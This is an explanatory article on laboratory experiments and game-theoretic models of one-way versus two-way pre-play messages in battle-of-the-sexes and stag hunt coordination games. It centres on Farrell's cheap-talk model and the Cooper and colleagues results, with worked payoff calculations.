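# One-way and two-way messages before play in stag hunt and battle-of-the-sexes experiments

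## The two games and the two ways of exchanging messages

Pre-play communication is the exchange of messages between players before they choose their actions in a game. Economists have studied it in the laboratory since the late 1980s, often with two small coordination games, the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) found that a message from one player worked better than messages from both. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) found the opposite in the stag hunt, though later experiments qualify that result.

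In both games, two players each choose one of two actions at the same time. A payoff table lists each player's payoff for every pair of actions. Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* presents both games with small whole numbers as payoffs.

### The battle of the sexes

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, tell the usual story for battle of the sexes. Pat and Chris work in different places and must each decide whether to spend the evening at the opera or at a prize fight. Both would rather be together than apart, but Pat would rather meet at the fight and Chris at the opera. Each can therefore insist (go to their own favourite) or give way (go to the other's).

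| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 gives way | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The number before the comma is Player 1's payoff, and the number after it is Player 2's. If both players insist on their preferred event, they end up in different places and get nothing. They also end up in different places if both give way, each at the event the other prefers.

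Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that names such as "opera" and "fight" hide what makes the game hard, because the same word means the preferred choice for one player and a concession for the other. Calling the actions "insist" and "give way" shows that the two players are in identical positions. The labels also affect how to read the messages, since two players who both announce "opera" have agreed, but two who both announce "insist" have clashed.

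An equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing only their own. Suppose Player 1 insists and Player 2 gives way. Player 1 gets 3 and would get 0 by giving way too. Player 2 gets 1 and would get 0 by insisting. This is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which Player 2 insists and Player 1 gives way. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way.

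There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that the players pick their actions at random with fixed probabilities. A player is willing to randomise only when both actions pay the same on average. Let *p* be the probability that the partner insists. Insisting then pays 3 × (1 − *p*), since it earns 3 when the partner gives way and nothing otherwise, and giving way pays 1 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* = 3/4. So in the mixed equilibrium each player insists three times out of four, and the results are poor:

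- They coordinate with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, which is 37.5%.
- They both insist 56.25% of the time and both give way 6.25% of the time.
- Each earns 0.75 on average.

That 0.75 is less than the 1 point a player gets by accepting the partner's favourite outcome for certain. The same is true with other payoffs. If a player gets *a* from their preferred outcome and *b* from the other one, their average in the mixed equilibrium is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is always below *b*. The further apart *a* and *b* are, the more often the players fail to coordinate. With the payoffs of 2 and 1 in Farrell and Rabin's version of the game, they coordinate about 44% of the time rather than 37.5%.

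Ellingsen and Östling grant that it makes some sense to assume people who cannot talk behave this way in the battle of the sexes, but they doubt that newcomers to games in general will reach any equilibrium by reasoning alone. The 37.5% is best read as a benchmark for roughly how often two identical players will coordinate when they have no way to decide which of them should yield. If they could toss a coin to decide, they would coordinate every time and earn 2 points each on average.

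### The stag hunt

Two hunters must each decide in the morning what to hunt. A stag takes both of them. A hare takes only one.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

This game also has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 9 to 8. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 7 to 0. But here both players prefer the same equilibrium, because hunting stag together gives each of them more than hunting hare together. Game theorists call such an equilibrium payoff-dominant.

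Hunting stag is risky because a player who does so gets 0 if the partner hunts hare. If the partner is equally likely to choose either action, hunting stag averages (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 and hunting hare averages (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. In symmetric games like these two, the action with the higher average against such a partner is risk-dominant. In this stag hunt it is hare, by a wide margin.

How sure would a player have to be? Let *q* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Stag pays 9*q*, and hare pays 8*q* + 7 × (1 − *q*). Stag is the better choice only when *q* is above 7/8. The reason is easy to see in the table: against a stag hunter, choosing stag gains a single point over hare, and against a hare hunter it loses seven, so the odds on the partner have to be better than seven to one. (If both players hunt stag with probability exactly 7/8, that is the game's mixed equilibrium.)

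The threshold is lower when hunting stag alone pays more. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested two versions of the game. The first multiplied these payoffs by ten, which leaves the threshold at 7/8. The second also gave a lone stag hunter 50 instead of nothing, which lowers the threshold to two-thirds.

Theorists have not settled which kind of dominance should determine the equilibrium players select. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave weight to both in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. According to Charness, Harsanyi had changed his mind by 1995 and wanted to use risk dominance alone.

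Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance helps much in the battle of the sexes. No equilibrium is payoff-dominant, because each player prefers a different one. Insisting is the risk-dominant action, since it pays 1.5 on average against a partner who flips a coin, while giving way pays 0.5. But if both players insist, they get nothing.

The players face a different problem in each game. In the battle of the sexes, they have to settle who gives way. A good outcome requires them to do different things, but nothing in their positions distinguishes them, so they need a difference that both can see and act on. Crawford calls this remedy symmetry breaking. In the stag hunt, both players know that a good outcome requires them both to hunt stag, but each is unsure whether the other will. The remedy is reassurance, which is anything that raises a player's confidence in the partner above the threshold.

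### One-way messages and two-way exchanges

Messages can in principle supply either remedy, even if they are only talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag" leaves all the payoffs in the table unchanged and is not obliged to hunt stag, and the partner cannot check the statement before choosing. Farrell had in mind firms thinking of entering a market with room for only one of them, where the payoffs resemble those in the battle of the sexes.

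With a one-way message, one player (the sender) announces an intended action and the other (the receiver) only listens, and then both choose their actions. The receiver can base their choice on the announcement, but the sender learns nothing about the receiver.

In a two-way exchange, both players announce an intended action. In most of the experiments they do so simultaneously, so neither can adjust to the other's announcement and the two may conflict. In the battle of the sexes, if one player announces "insist" and the other "give way", the announcements describe an equilibrium and the players can carry them out. If both announce "insist", or both "give way", the announcements match no equilibrium and the players are deadlocked. In the stag hunt, two announcements of "stag" describe an equilibrium.

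Players can also speak in turn. *The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* (2019) reports experiments on several arrangements, including one in which players take turns chatting in their own words. Taking turns changes the battle of the sexes considerably, because the later speaker has already heard a proposal and can accept it. "Two-way exchange" means that both players send messages simultaneously, unless the text mentions turns.

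All these messages are about intentions, but cheap talk can also be about facts that only one player knows. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, had people play a battle of the sexes in which each player held private information and could report it before playing. About 80% of the reports were truthful, and payoffs were higher with one-way talk than with two-way talk.

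### When a message gives a reason to believe it

Theory alone is not enough to predict what such messages will do. Farrell and Rabin explain that it can always be rational for everyone to treat cheap talk as noise. If the receiver ignores messages, the sender has no reason to choose one over another, so the receiver is right to ignore them. They find this absurd as a description of people who share a language. They argue that people usually start from the literal meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They turn that question into two tests.

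A message is self-committing if the sender wants to carry it out once the receiver believes it. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because a receiver who believes it will hunt stag too, and the sender then gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is not self-committing. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two partners choose high or low effort, and low effort gives a partner one point more whatever the other does, so the speaker would break a promise of high effort even if the listener believed it.

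A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when the sender intends to carry it out. In the battle of the sexes, "I will insist" is self-signalling. A sender who means to insist wants the partner to believe the message and give way, which gives the sender a payoff of 3. A sender who means to give way gains nothing by sending it, because if the partner believed it, both would give way and the sender would get 0 instead of the 1 they get when the partner insists.

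The definitions in Baliga and Morris (2002), *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, help to distinguish the two tests, which are easy to confuse. To test whether a message is self-committing, we hold the receiver's response fixed and check whether the sender would prefer a different action. If the sender is Player 1, this means comparing payoffs down a column of the table. To test whether a message is self-signalling, we hold the sender's action fixed and check which response the sender would prefer, which means comparing payoffs along a row.

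"I will hunt stag" passes the column test but fails the row test. A sender who has already decided on hare gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and only 7 if the partner hunts hare, and so still wants the partner to believe the message. For this reason, the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that the receiver learns nothing from the message. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) later found experimental support for his objection.

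Small changes in payoffs can determine whether a message is self-signalling. Baliga and Morris imagine two firms that can each invest at a cost of 90, with a return of 100 to each if both invest and none otherwise. Each firm's investment also has a side effect on the other firm. If the side effect is a gain of 1, a firm that plans to stay out still wants its neighbour to invest, so "I will invest" is self-committing but not self-signalling. If it is a loss of 1, a firm that plans to stay out has no reason to claim that it will invest, so the message is both self-committing and self-signalling.

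### A typical laboratory session

The participants in these experiments are volunteers, often students. In the standard design that Crawford describes, the experimenter explains the game publicly to everyone, then pairs participants randomly and anonymously to play it once. Participants usually learn what their partner did, and the experimenter then pairs them again, generally with someone else, for another single play. This is meant to give them practice with the game without letting them build up trust with a particular partner or take revenge. The points they earn determine either how much money they receive or their chance of winning a prize. They communicate only through a computer or notes that the experimenter carries, and in the more structured experiments they can send only the names of the actions.

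Charness, for example, ran his Barcelona sessions with pen and paper. Most had 12 or 18 participants, who sat at desks separated by dividers and played ten rounds. He chose the senders at random each round. Each sender marked A or B on a slip that read "I intend to play [A or B]", and each receiver got a blank slip so that nobody could see who was sending. Charness collected the slips, passed the messages to the right receivers, and only then had everyone mark their actual choice on a separate form. He drew partners from fixed groups of six so that behaviour in one group could not influence another. The participants did not know about these groups. He paid them in private, about $10 each on average.

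Neutral letters instead of "stag" and "hare" keep the story from suggesting an answer. However, Ellingsen and Östling note that repeated rounds make most of this evidence ill-suited to testing their theory, which is about how people behave the first time they meet a game. They also warn that the tables show money, and people may care about other things, such as what their partner gets.

The usual measure of success is the coordination rate, the share of plays that end in an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, only the payoff-dominant equilibrium counts, because two players who both hunt hare have reached the equilibrium with the lower payoff. The protocol contrast is the coordination rate with a one-way message minus the rate with a two-way exchange in the same task. By the averages that Ellingsen and Östling cite, the contrast was plus 40 percentage points in the 1989 battle of the sexes (95%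 against 55%) and minus 38 in the 1992 stag hunt (53% against 91%).

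## What one-way and two-way messages did in the battle of the sexes

### The 1989 experiment

Cooper and colleagues compared four versions of the battle of the sexes: one without messages, one with a one-way message, one with a single round of two-way exchange, and one with three rounds. A player allowed to send a message could also stay silent.

Deloche (2004), in *Game theory and history of economic thought*, reports that the experimenters paired participants randomly and anonymously, as is standard, and paid them in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A cautious player might give way just to avoid ending up with nothing, which would make the results harder to interpret. In theory, the tickets remove that motive because each extra ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so a player who wants the prize should care only about the average number of tickets.

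| Messages before play | Coordination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% or 48% |
| One-way | 95% |
| Two-way, one round | 55% |
| Two-way, three rounds | 63% |

For play without messages, Ellingsen and Östling give 48%, averaged over several rounds, and cite only the 1989 paper. Crawford gives 41% and cites that paper and two later ones by the same team. He notes that researchers often test equilibrium theories on the last rounds of a session, once behaviour has settled, so the two summaries may cover different rounds or sessions. Neither Crawford nor Ellingsen and Östling explain the difference.

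One-way messages added 47 or 54 percentage points, depending on the baseline, so the choice of baseline hardly changes the conclusion about them. It matters more for a single two-way exchange, which added 7 points on one baseline and 14 on the other.

If two people each tossed a fair coin to decide whether to insist, they would coordinate 50% of the time. Players without messages coordinated slightly less often than that, and players with one round of two-way messages only slightly more often. Even so, Deloche reports that players without messages insisted less often than the mixed equilibrium predicts, and as a result coordinated more often than it predicts.

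### Who gained, and who stayed silent

One-way messages almost always led to the sender's favourite outcome. In a line that Cabrales and colleagues quote from the 1989 paper, the sender "simply chooses his preferred equilibrium and the receiver best responds." Charness writes that in a version of the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, a one-way signal should make it easy to coordinate, but the outcome depends on which player sends it.

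With payoffs of 3 and 1 again, the receiver does about as well with one-way messages as with none. If pairs coordinate 95% of the time, always on the sender's favourite, the sender averages 2.85 and the receiver 0.95. With no messages and a 48% coordination rate, both players average 0.96 if the two outcomes are equally common. On the same assumption, both average 1.10 in a two-way exchange with a 55% coordination rate.

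On these numbers, the sender takes the whole gain from a one-way message. The receiver does about as well as with no messages at all, and slightly worse than in a two-way exchange. But a player who is equally likely to be the sender or the receiver averages 1.90, far more than under either alternative. (The payoffs are only an illustration. A wider or narrower gap between them might change the coordination rates as well.)

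Players do not accept every unequal outcome that someone proposes. Crawford describes an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which players could not send messages but heard a public, nonbinding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the suggestion was one of three equally good and equally fair equilibria, players coordinated 98% of the time, against 40% without a suggestion. When it was an unfair equilibrium, the rate was only 16%. These games differed from the battle of the sexes, so the rates are not directly comparable. One likely reason players accept an unequal outcome from a sender but not from an outside suggestion is that a sender who announces "I will insist" has an obvious interest in insisting, and a receiver who resists can expect to get nothing.

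Ellingsen and Östling report that 27% of players sent no message in the two-way exchange, compared with 5% when messages were one-way. They suggest that people with a slight preference for telling the truth may stay silent when they do not yet know what they will do. That fits the difference, since a one-way sender can decide to insist on their preferred outcome, while a player in a two-way exchange may want to hear from the partner first.

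Silence also makes the 55% figure harder to interpret. If partners chose independently whether to stay silent, exactly one player spoke in about 39% of pairs (2 × 0.27 × 0.73), which in effect gave those pairs a one-way message. If these pairs coordinated 95% of the time, the remaining pairs coordinated only about 29% of the time, well below the rate without messages. Either players coordinated less often after clashing announcements than with no announcements, or a lone message helped less when the partner could have spoken too.

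### Breaking the symmetry

As the second possibility suggests, one-way messages create a difference between the players before anyone has announced anything, because one player is the sender, the other is not, and both know it. In a two-way exchange the players' positions stay identical, so any difference has to come from what they happen to announce. Farrell modelled this with players who randomise their announcements until the two announcements fit an equilibrium. More rounds give the players more chances to differ but never guarantee that they will. Crawford judges the experimental rates to be very close to those Farrell's analysis predicts.

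One-way messages could therefore work for two reasons. The receiver learns what the sender intends to do, and the role of sender marks one player as the natural winner. The 1989 experiment cannot separate the two, because no player had the role without also being able to send a message.

In a later experiment by the same team, reported in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one player take a certain payoff instead of playing the game. Some theorists expect this choice to work like a message. Suppose the certain payoff is 2, and the game again pays 3 to the player who gets their preferred outcome and 1 to the other. A player who turns down 2 must be hoping for 3, which they can get only by insisting on their preferred outcome. The partner can work this out and give way. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

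The reasoning fails if the certain payoff is only 0.5. A player who plans to give way and collect 1 would also turn down 0.5, so the partner learns nothing from the refusal, and the option should not affect play.

The outside option changed how people played, but Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction. Play shifted towards the favourite outcome of the player who had the option, even when the option was too small for forward induction to apply. The researchers attributed part of the effect to a focal point, an outcome that stands out and so attracts players who need to coordinate. Only one player had an outside option, which was enough to distinguish the two players. In a related version, one player moved first and the other chose without learning what the first had done. This is strategically the same as moving at the same time, yet players used the order of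 moves to coordinate.

Gratitude could also explain part of the effect of an outside option, since a partner may want to repay someone who gave up a guaranteed payoff to play. But the effect remains when experimenters remove that motive.

If a difference in roles can shift play without any message, some of the success of one-way messages in 1989 probably came from the sender role itself, though how much is unclear. Researchers could test this directly by calling one player the sender without letting that player send anything, then comparing the coordination rate with the 95% achieved with real senders.

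### When players know different things

Ellingsen and Östling caution that the evidence on games like the battle of the sexes may look consistent only because there are so few studies. Two later experiments found much smaller differences between one-way and two-way messages, but both experiments changed the game considerably.

Cabrales and colleagues studied players who know what their partner prefers but not how strongly. In one of their examples, a team of researchers is choosing statistical software. Everyone may know who likes R and who likes Stata, but not how much each would mind switching.

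In the experiment, a player earned £1 if the pair settled on that player's favourite outcome, and either 65p or 90p if they settled on the partner's. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. Only the player knew which of the two lower amounts applied to them, but everyone knew the chances were 60% for 65p and 40% for 90p. In their messages, players reported this amount. The experimenters recruited 144 students at the University of York, assigned 48 to each of three conditions (one-way messages, two-way messages and no messages), and had them play 20 rounds with changing partners.

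The pair earns most in total when the player who loses less gives way. With one-way messages, this suggests a rule in which a sender who reports 90p gives way and a sender who reports 65p gets their favourite outcome. Selfish players should not be able to sustain this rule, because a sender whose true amount is 90p can earn an extra 10p by claiming 65p, so receivers have no reason to trust the claim. Yet 79% of senders with 90p told the truth. Cabrales and colleagues point out that honesty would be the better choice for these senders if avoiding a lie were worth more than 10p to them.

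Senders therefore got their favourite outcome much less often than in 1989. Pairs reached the sender's favourite outcome 62% of the time after a report of 65p, and the receiver's favourite 72% of the time after a report of 90p. Only 54% of coordinated plays ended in the sender's favourite outcome.

Overall, pairs coordinated 69% of the time with one-way messages, 63% with two-way messages and 52% with none. The coordination rate was 7 percentage points higher with one-way than with two-way messages, compared with 40 points higher in 1989. This difference was at best marginally significant, in the last five rounds (p = 0.086). The difference in payoffs was significant over the last ten rounds (p = 0.037).

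The contrast was smaller partly because receivers resisted more. After hearing a sender report 65p, receivers gave way 81% of the time if doing so would get them 90p, but 66% of the time if it would get them only 65p. The receivers who would get 65p had as good a claim to their favourite outcome as the sender did, but they had no way to tell the sender.

The two-way messages also worked better than in 1989 in one respect, because they could reveal a real difference between the players. When both players told the truth, pairs with different amounts coordinated 80% of the time. Pairs with the same amount coordinated 52% of the time, which was also the overall rate without messages. Learning that they were in the same position did not help them decide who should give way.

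In the sessions without messages, participants kept the label "Player 1" or "Player 2" throughout. In the 276 plays in which both had the same amount at stake, pairs reached Player 1's favourite outcome 85 times and Player 2's 52 times. They therefore coordinated about 50% of the time, no more often than if each player had tossed a coin. The labels may have tilted outcomes towards Player 1, but so may the order of the actions, since Player 1's favourite was listed first. A difference in roles probably has to be more conspicuous than this to settle who gives way.

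### When the same two people keep playing

In *Communication and Coordination in a Two-Stage Game*, Bjedov, Madiès and Villeval (2015) found almost no difference between one-way and two-way communication. Their game resembles the problem of two firms that can avoid a price war by offering products of different quality. Both players first choose between A and B. After learning each other's choice, they choose between X and Y. Their combined earnings are highest if they choose different options in both stages, but one then earns more than the other. If they make the same choice in the first stage, they face a less rewarding conflict in the second.

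The experimenters recruited 162 participants in Lyon and kept each pair together for 20 periods. In the two-way condition, partners could chat in their own words for a minute before each period. In the one-way condition, only one partner could write, for 20 seconds, and it was the same partner every time.

| | No messages | One-way | Two-way | Contrast (points) | Partners | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
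| Cooper and colleagues (1989) | 41% or 48% | 95% | 55% | +40 | Changing | Intended actions |
| Cabrales and colleagues | 52% | 69% | 63% | +7 | Changing | Private payoffs |
| Bjedov and colleagues | 53% | 87% | 86% | +1 | Fixed | Free chat |

The fixed pairs probably explain much of this result, because they allowed partners to take turns. Of the pairs with one-way communication, 77% alternated who got the better outcome. Suppose again that the outcomes pay 3 and 1. Over 20 periods, alternating gives each player 40 points whoever starts, while always giving way yields only 20. A player who gives way in one period can expect the better outcome in the next, so partners have little reason to compete for it. In the 1989 experiment, players faced strangers and could not arrange to take turns.

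The chat also let partners make a proposal, read the reply and agree, whereas the players in 1989 had to announce their intentions simultaneously. Deloche similarly argues that announcing in turn works better than announcing simultaneously. He bases this on eleven letters between the economists Léon Walras and Augustin Cournot, which he treats as a battle of the sexes over who deserved credit for their ideas, but a single correspondence is thin evidence.

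After some practice, pairs with either kind of communication coordinated so often that there was also little room for a difference between them. In the last five periods, coordination reached 93% with one-way communication and 95% with two-way. The two-way pairs were also slightly ahead in the first five periods, with 74% compared to 68%. Pairs without communication improved from 36% to 68% over the same 20 periods, but still coordinated less often than the others.

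The comparison is harder to interpret because Bjedov and colleagues gave the right to send messages to the partner who had done better in a memory task, and told participants so. They acknowledge that this gave one-way pairs an extra difference between partners to coordinate on, which two-way pairs lacked. If it helped, one-way communication would have done worse without it, and two-way chat might have done better than one-way. But they also saw a risk that senders would treat their higher status as a reason to claim the better outcome more often, which would have hurt the one-way pairs. They suggest that separating these effects would require further conditions in which everyone takes the memory task and knows how their partner compares.

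## Why simultaneous messages deadlock when preferences differ

In 1987, Farrell modelled simultaneous messages between two players who understand the game perfectly but have nothing to tell them apart. The messages help, but however many rounds the players exchange, neither expects to earn more than they would by accepting the partner's favourite outcome.

### The rules of Farrell's model

Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, sets out the payoffs in Farrell's story of two firms and a market with room for one. A firm earns *M* if it enters alone and *B* if it stays out while the other enters. Each loses *L* if both enter, and each gets nothing if both stay out. Rasmusen calls a positive *B* a special assumption, because a firm that stays out would ordinarily earn the same whatever its rival did. The assumption makes sense if the two firms also compete elsewhere and entering this market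 raises the rival's costs there. With *M* = 3, *B* = 1 and *L* = 0, the entry game becomes the battle of the sexes used so far.

Under the rules Crawford describes, the firms go through one or more rounds before playing, and in each round both announce "insist" or "give way" at the same time. The first pair of announcements that fits an equilibrium ends the talking, and both firms take it as the literal truth and carry it out. They ignore every other pair. If the rounds run out without a fitting pair, they play the mixed equilibrium, as they would have without announcements. Both firms use the same strategy throughout because nothing in their positions or earlier announcements gives them a reason to behave differently from each other.

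### What a round of messages is worth

Let *a* be a player's payoff from their preferred equilibrium and *b* their payoff from the other one. Let *V* be each player's expected payoff if this round's announcements do not point to the same equilibrium. With only one round of announcements, *V* is the expected payoff from the mixed equilibrium, which is 0.75 when *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.

Suppose the partner announces "insist" with probability *p*. The two possible announcements are then worth:

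- "insist": *pV* + (1 − *p*)*a*
- "give way": *pb* + (1 − *p*)*V*

A player will randomise only if these are equal, which gives

*p* = (*a* − *V*)/(*a* + *b* − 2*V*).

When *V* = 0.75, each player announces "insist" with probability 2.25/2.5 = 0.9. One round of messages raises each player's expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.975.

Only 18% of pairs reach agreement through their messages (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The other 82% fall back on the mixed equilibrium and coordinate by chance 37.5% of the time. The overall coordination rate is therefore 48.75%, of which 30.75 percentage points come from chance.

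Adding an earlier round means repeating the calculation with 0.975 in place of 0.75. Each player now insists 98.8% of the time in the first of the two rounds, the value rises to about 0.9997, and coordination reaches 49.98%.

Why does the second round add so little? A player who faces a good fallback has less to fear from a clash, and so insists more. The prospect of another chance to agree uses up most of the benefit of having one. A little algebra shows how fast this happens. If *V*′ is the value after adding a round, then

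*b* − *V*′ = (*b* − *V*)²/(*a* + *b* − 2*V*).

The shortfall from *b* is roughly squared each time, so it soon becomes tiny, but it never reaches zero.

The ceiling can also be explained without algebra. A player who randomises must expect the same payoff from giving way as from insisting. Giving way earns *b* if the partner insists and the fallback *V* if the partner also gives way, so the player's expected payoff is below *b* as long as *V* is below *b*.

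The ceiling on payoffs also limits coordination. Each success earns the pair *a* + *b* in total, so if the players earn nothing when they fail to coordinate, the coordination rate cannot exceed 2*b*/(*a* + *b*). This limit is 50% for payoffs of 3 and 1, 67% for 2 and 1, and 95% for 1.1 and 1. Farrell is therefore right that even a small conflict prevents complete coordination, but a small conflict lowers the limit only slightly. If *a* and *b* are equal, both players announce each action half the time, and each extra round of messages halves the remaining failures, so coordination approaches 100%.

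### Predictions and results

| Messages before play | Predicted, payoffs 3 and 1 | Predicted, payoffs 2 and 1 | Observed in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44% | 41% or 48% |
| Two-way, one round | 48.75% | 62% | 55% |
| Two-way, three rounds | 50% | 67% | 63% |

The table gives two sets of predictions because the comparison depends heavily on the payoffs. Ellingsen and Östling use payoffs of 3 and 1 to illustrate the model. Deloche reports that players without messages coordinated more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. This also favours the 3-to-1 ratio, at least on Crawford's figure of 41%, which is above the 37.5% predicted for that ratio but below the 44% predicted for the other.

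With payoffs of 3 and 1, people did better than the model predicted in every condition. The model was about right on the effect of a single round, predicting a gain of 11 percentage points when the observed gain was 7 or 14, depending on the baseline. It was much less accurate for further rounds. It predicted that going from one round to three would add about 1 point, but the observed gain was 8.

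The model probably goes wrong by underestimating how often people give way in early rounds. With three rounds, it predicts that 0.03% of pairs agree in the first round, 2.4% in the second and 17.6% in the third, and that 80% never agree. If pairs in the experiment who failed to agree coordinated as often as pairs who never had messages, the observed rates imply that 13% to 24% of pairs reached agreement through messages with one round, close to the predicted 18%. With three rounds, the figure is 29% to 37%, well above the predicted 20%. To hold out as the model predicts, a player has to work backwards from the last round and trust the partner to do the same.

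A dislike of open conflict could also explain some of the gap. Suppose that when both players insist, each feels half a point worse off than the zero in the table. This works like Farrell's loss *L* and makes players insist less when they choose their actions. The predictions become 44% without messages, 57% with one round and 58% with three, much closer to the results. But half a point is an arbitrary figure that happens to fit, and nothing in the coordination rates shows that players felt this way. The model also doesn't account for the many players who stayed silent.

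Farrell's 1988 companion analysis predicts that one-way messages always succeed. Crawford explains that the receiver believes any suggestion both players would want to follow, so in this game the sender gets their favourite outcome every time. With one round of messages, the two analyses predict a success rate 51 percentage points higher for one-way than for two-way messages, compared with the 40 observed. As the number of rounds increases, the predicted gap approaches (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is larger when the players' interests conflict more and zero when they want the same thing.

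### What the symmetry assumption contributes

Two identical players could toss fair coins to choose their announcements, and toss again to choose their actions if the announcements clashed. They would coordinate 75% of the time after one round of announcements and 94% after three, so symmetry alone does not hold coordination down to 50%. But neither player would want to keep to the coin. With payoffs of 3 and 1, announcing "insist" to a partner who tosses coins is worth 2 on average, while announcing "give way" is worth 1. The players have to randomise because they are symmetric, and their conflicting preferences make them more likely to insist.

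Without the assumption, Farrell's model would also allow one player always to insist and the other always to give way. They would coordinate perfectly, but two strangers have no way to know which of them should insist. Two copies of the same AI agent may lack even the small differences that two people might use to decide. Differences in temperament alone are not enough, because when bold and timid people meet at random and cannot talk, the chance that exactly one of them insists is at most 50%.

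Messages can do more when they reveal a real difference between players. Crawford describes an experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal in which groups of three decided who would contribute to a shared good. Each member privately knew their own cost of contributing, and all three simultaneously made one nonbinding announcement each. The groups coordinated their contributions very well and had some success in getting the members with the lowest costs to contribute, despite the incentive to lie. Crawford counts this as support for an extension of Farrell's model to private information.

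Farrell's ceiling also depends on which messages the players can send. Suppose they could announce "rock", "paper" or "scissors", and both understood that the winner would get their preferred outcome. Against a partner who chose at random, no announcement would be better than another, and each round would produce a winner two times out of three. After three rounds, 96% of pairs would have an agreement. The loser would have no reason to break it, since a player who resists a partner who insists earns nothing. Like Farrell's messages, these don't directly affect payoffs, but they let the players choose between the outcomes at random without tempting either to claim the better one.

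Heller and Kuzmics (2020) later reach a similarly optimistic result by a different approach in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*. They look for equilibria that would survive if players could always talk again and renegotiate. In these equilibria players never fail to coordinate, even though each has private preferences over the outcomes. Farrell's players, by contrast, end their talks with a fallback, though both would prefer either agreement.

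The assumption of equilibrium is also open to dispute. Farrell's 1988 paper showed that even unlimited talk does not guarantee an equilibrium in the game that follows unless the players are assumed to be in equilibrium while they talk. Matthew Rabin later dropped that assumption and derived bounds on what players can expect from unlimited talk, which Crawford describes as a generalisation of Farrell's limit. Miguel Costa-Gomes applied Rabin's approach to several bargaining and coordination experiments, including the 1989 one, and found that most of the results satisfied its restrictions.

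Ellingsen and Östling object that this weaker approach rules out nothing in a battle of the sexes without messages, so it cannot be used to determine whether messages improve coordination. Crawford (2017), in *Let's talk it over*, reanalyses Farrell's game with a level-k model and reaches very different conclusions about how well messages work.

### Both insist, or both give way

In Farrell's model with one round and payoffs of 3 and 1, both players announce "insist" 81% of the time and both announce "give way" 1% of the time, so almost every deadlock occurs because both players insist. The coordination rate alone is not enough to establish this. If each player instead announced "give way" 90% of the time, their announcements would still be compatible 18% of the time, but both would give way 81% of the time and both would insist only 1% of the time.

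Such politeness could make sense. If each player cared only about the partner's payoff, each would prefer the outcome that the other likes best, and the payoffs of 3 and 1 would in effect swap. The same formula would then have both players give way nine times out of ten, like two people who each hold the door for the other.

The two deadlocks call for different remedies. After two announcements of "insist", someone has to accept less than they asked for. After two of "give way", both players have offered to accept the worse outcome, so either could take the better one as long as the other does not also try to. Farrell's rules treat the two deadlocks the same way because both leave the players in identical positions, but people might treat them differently. A player who has just heard the partner offer to give way may well feel bolder in the next round, and if both do, they will both announce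 "insist".

### Speaking in turn

A single round of simultaneous messages gives players no mechanism for reaching agreement, as Cooper and Kühn observe of a different game. They expected taking turns to send messages to make agreement easier, especially with repetition.

Under Farrell's rule for believing messages, players in the battle of the sexes who take turns speaking coordinate every time, on the first speaker's favourite outcome. Suppose Player 1 announces "insist", Player 2 answers, and there is no further talk. Player 2 gets 1 by answering "give way" but 0.75 by answering "insist", because the players then fall back on the mixed equilibrium. Player 2 should therefore give way, and Player 1, who can foresee this, should open with "insist".

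Although this resembles the one-way result, the advantage comes from speaking second to last, not first, because the last speaker can only accept or bring about a deadlock. If Player 1 speaks once more at the end, Player 2 can answer "insist" with "insist", which leaves Player 1 to choose between giving way for 1 and a deadlock worth 0.75. Player 1 gives way, and Player 2 gets 3. In a conversation with no fixed end, neither player knows who will speak second to last, so holding out may again look attractive. Ellingsen and Östling defend simultaneous messages on similar grounds, arguing that they may capture the idea that the first and the last speaker both have some influence.

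Turn-taking also works in the laboratory when players can chat freely. *The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* combines experiments with a model based on a "feigned-ignorance principle", under which players ignore everything said unless they reach an agreement that leaves both at least as well off. A player who dislikes a proposal can act as if they had never heard it. In the battle of the sexes, even the player who gives way gets 1 instead of 0.75, so both have reason to honour an agreement. The model therefore predicts that talk will work there, and the experiments strongly support its main predictions.

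Free chat lets players take turns, but it also lets them give reasons, apologise or suggest a coin toss. In his talk *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, Crawford (2017) cited growing evidence that conversations in ordinary language work far better than fixed lists of messages, and added that no existing model could fully represent the difference. Some of the success of sequential chat may therefore come from the wording of the messages rather than their order.

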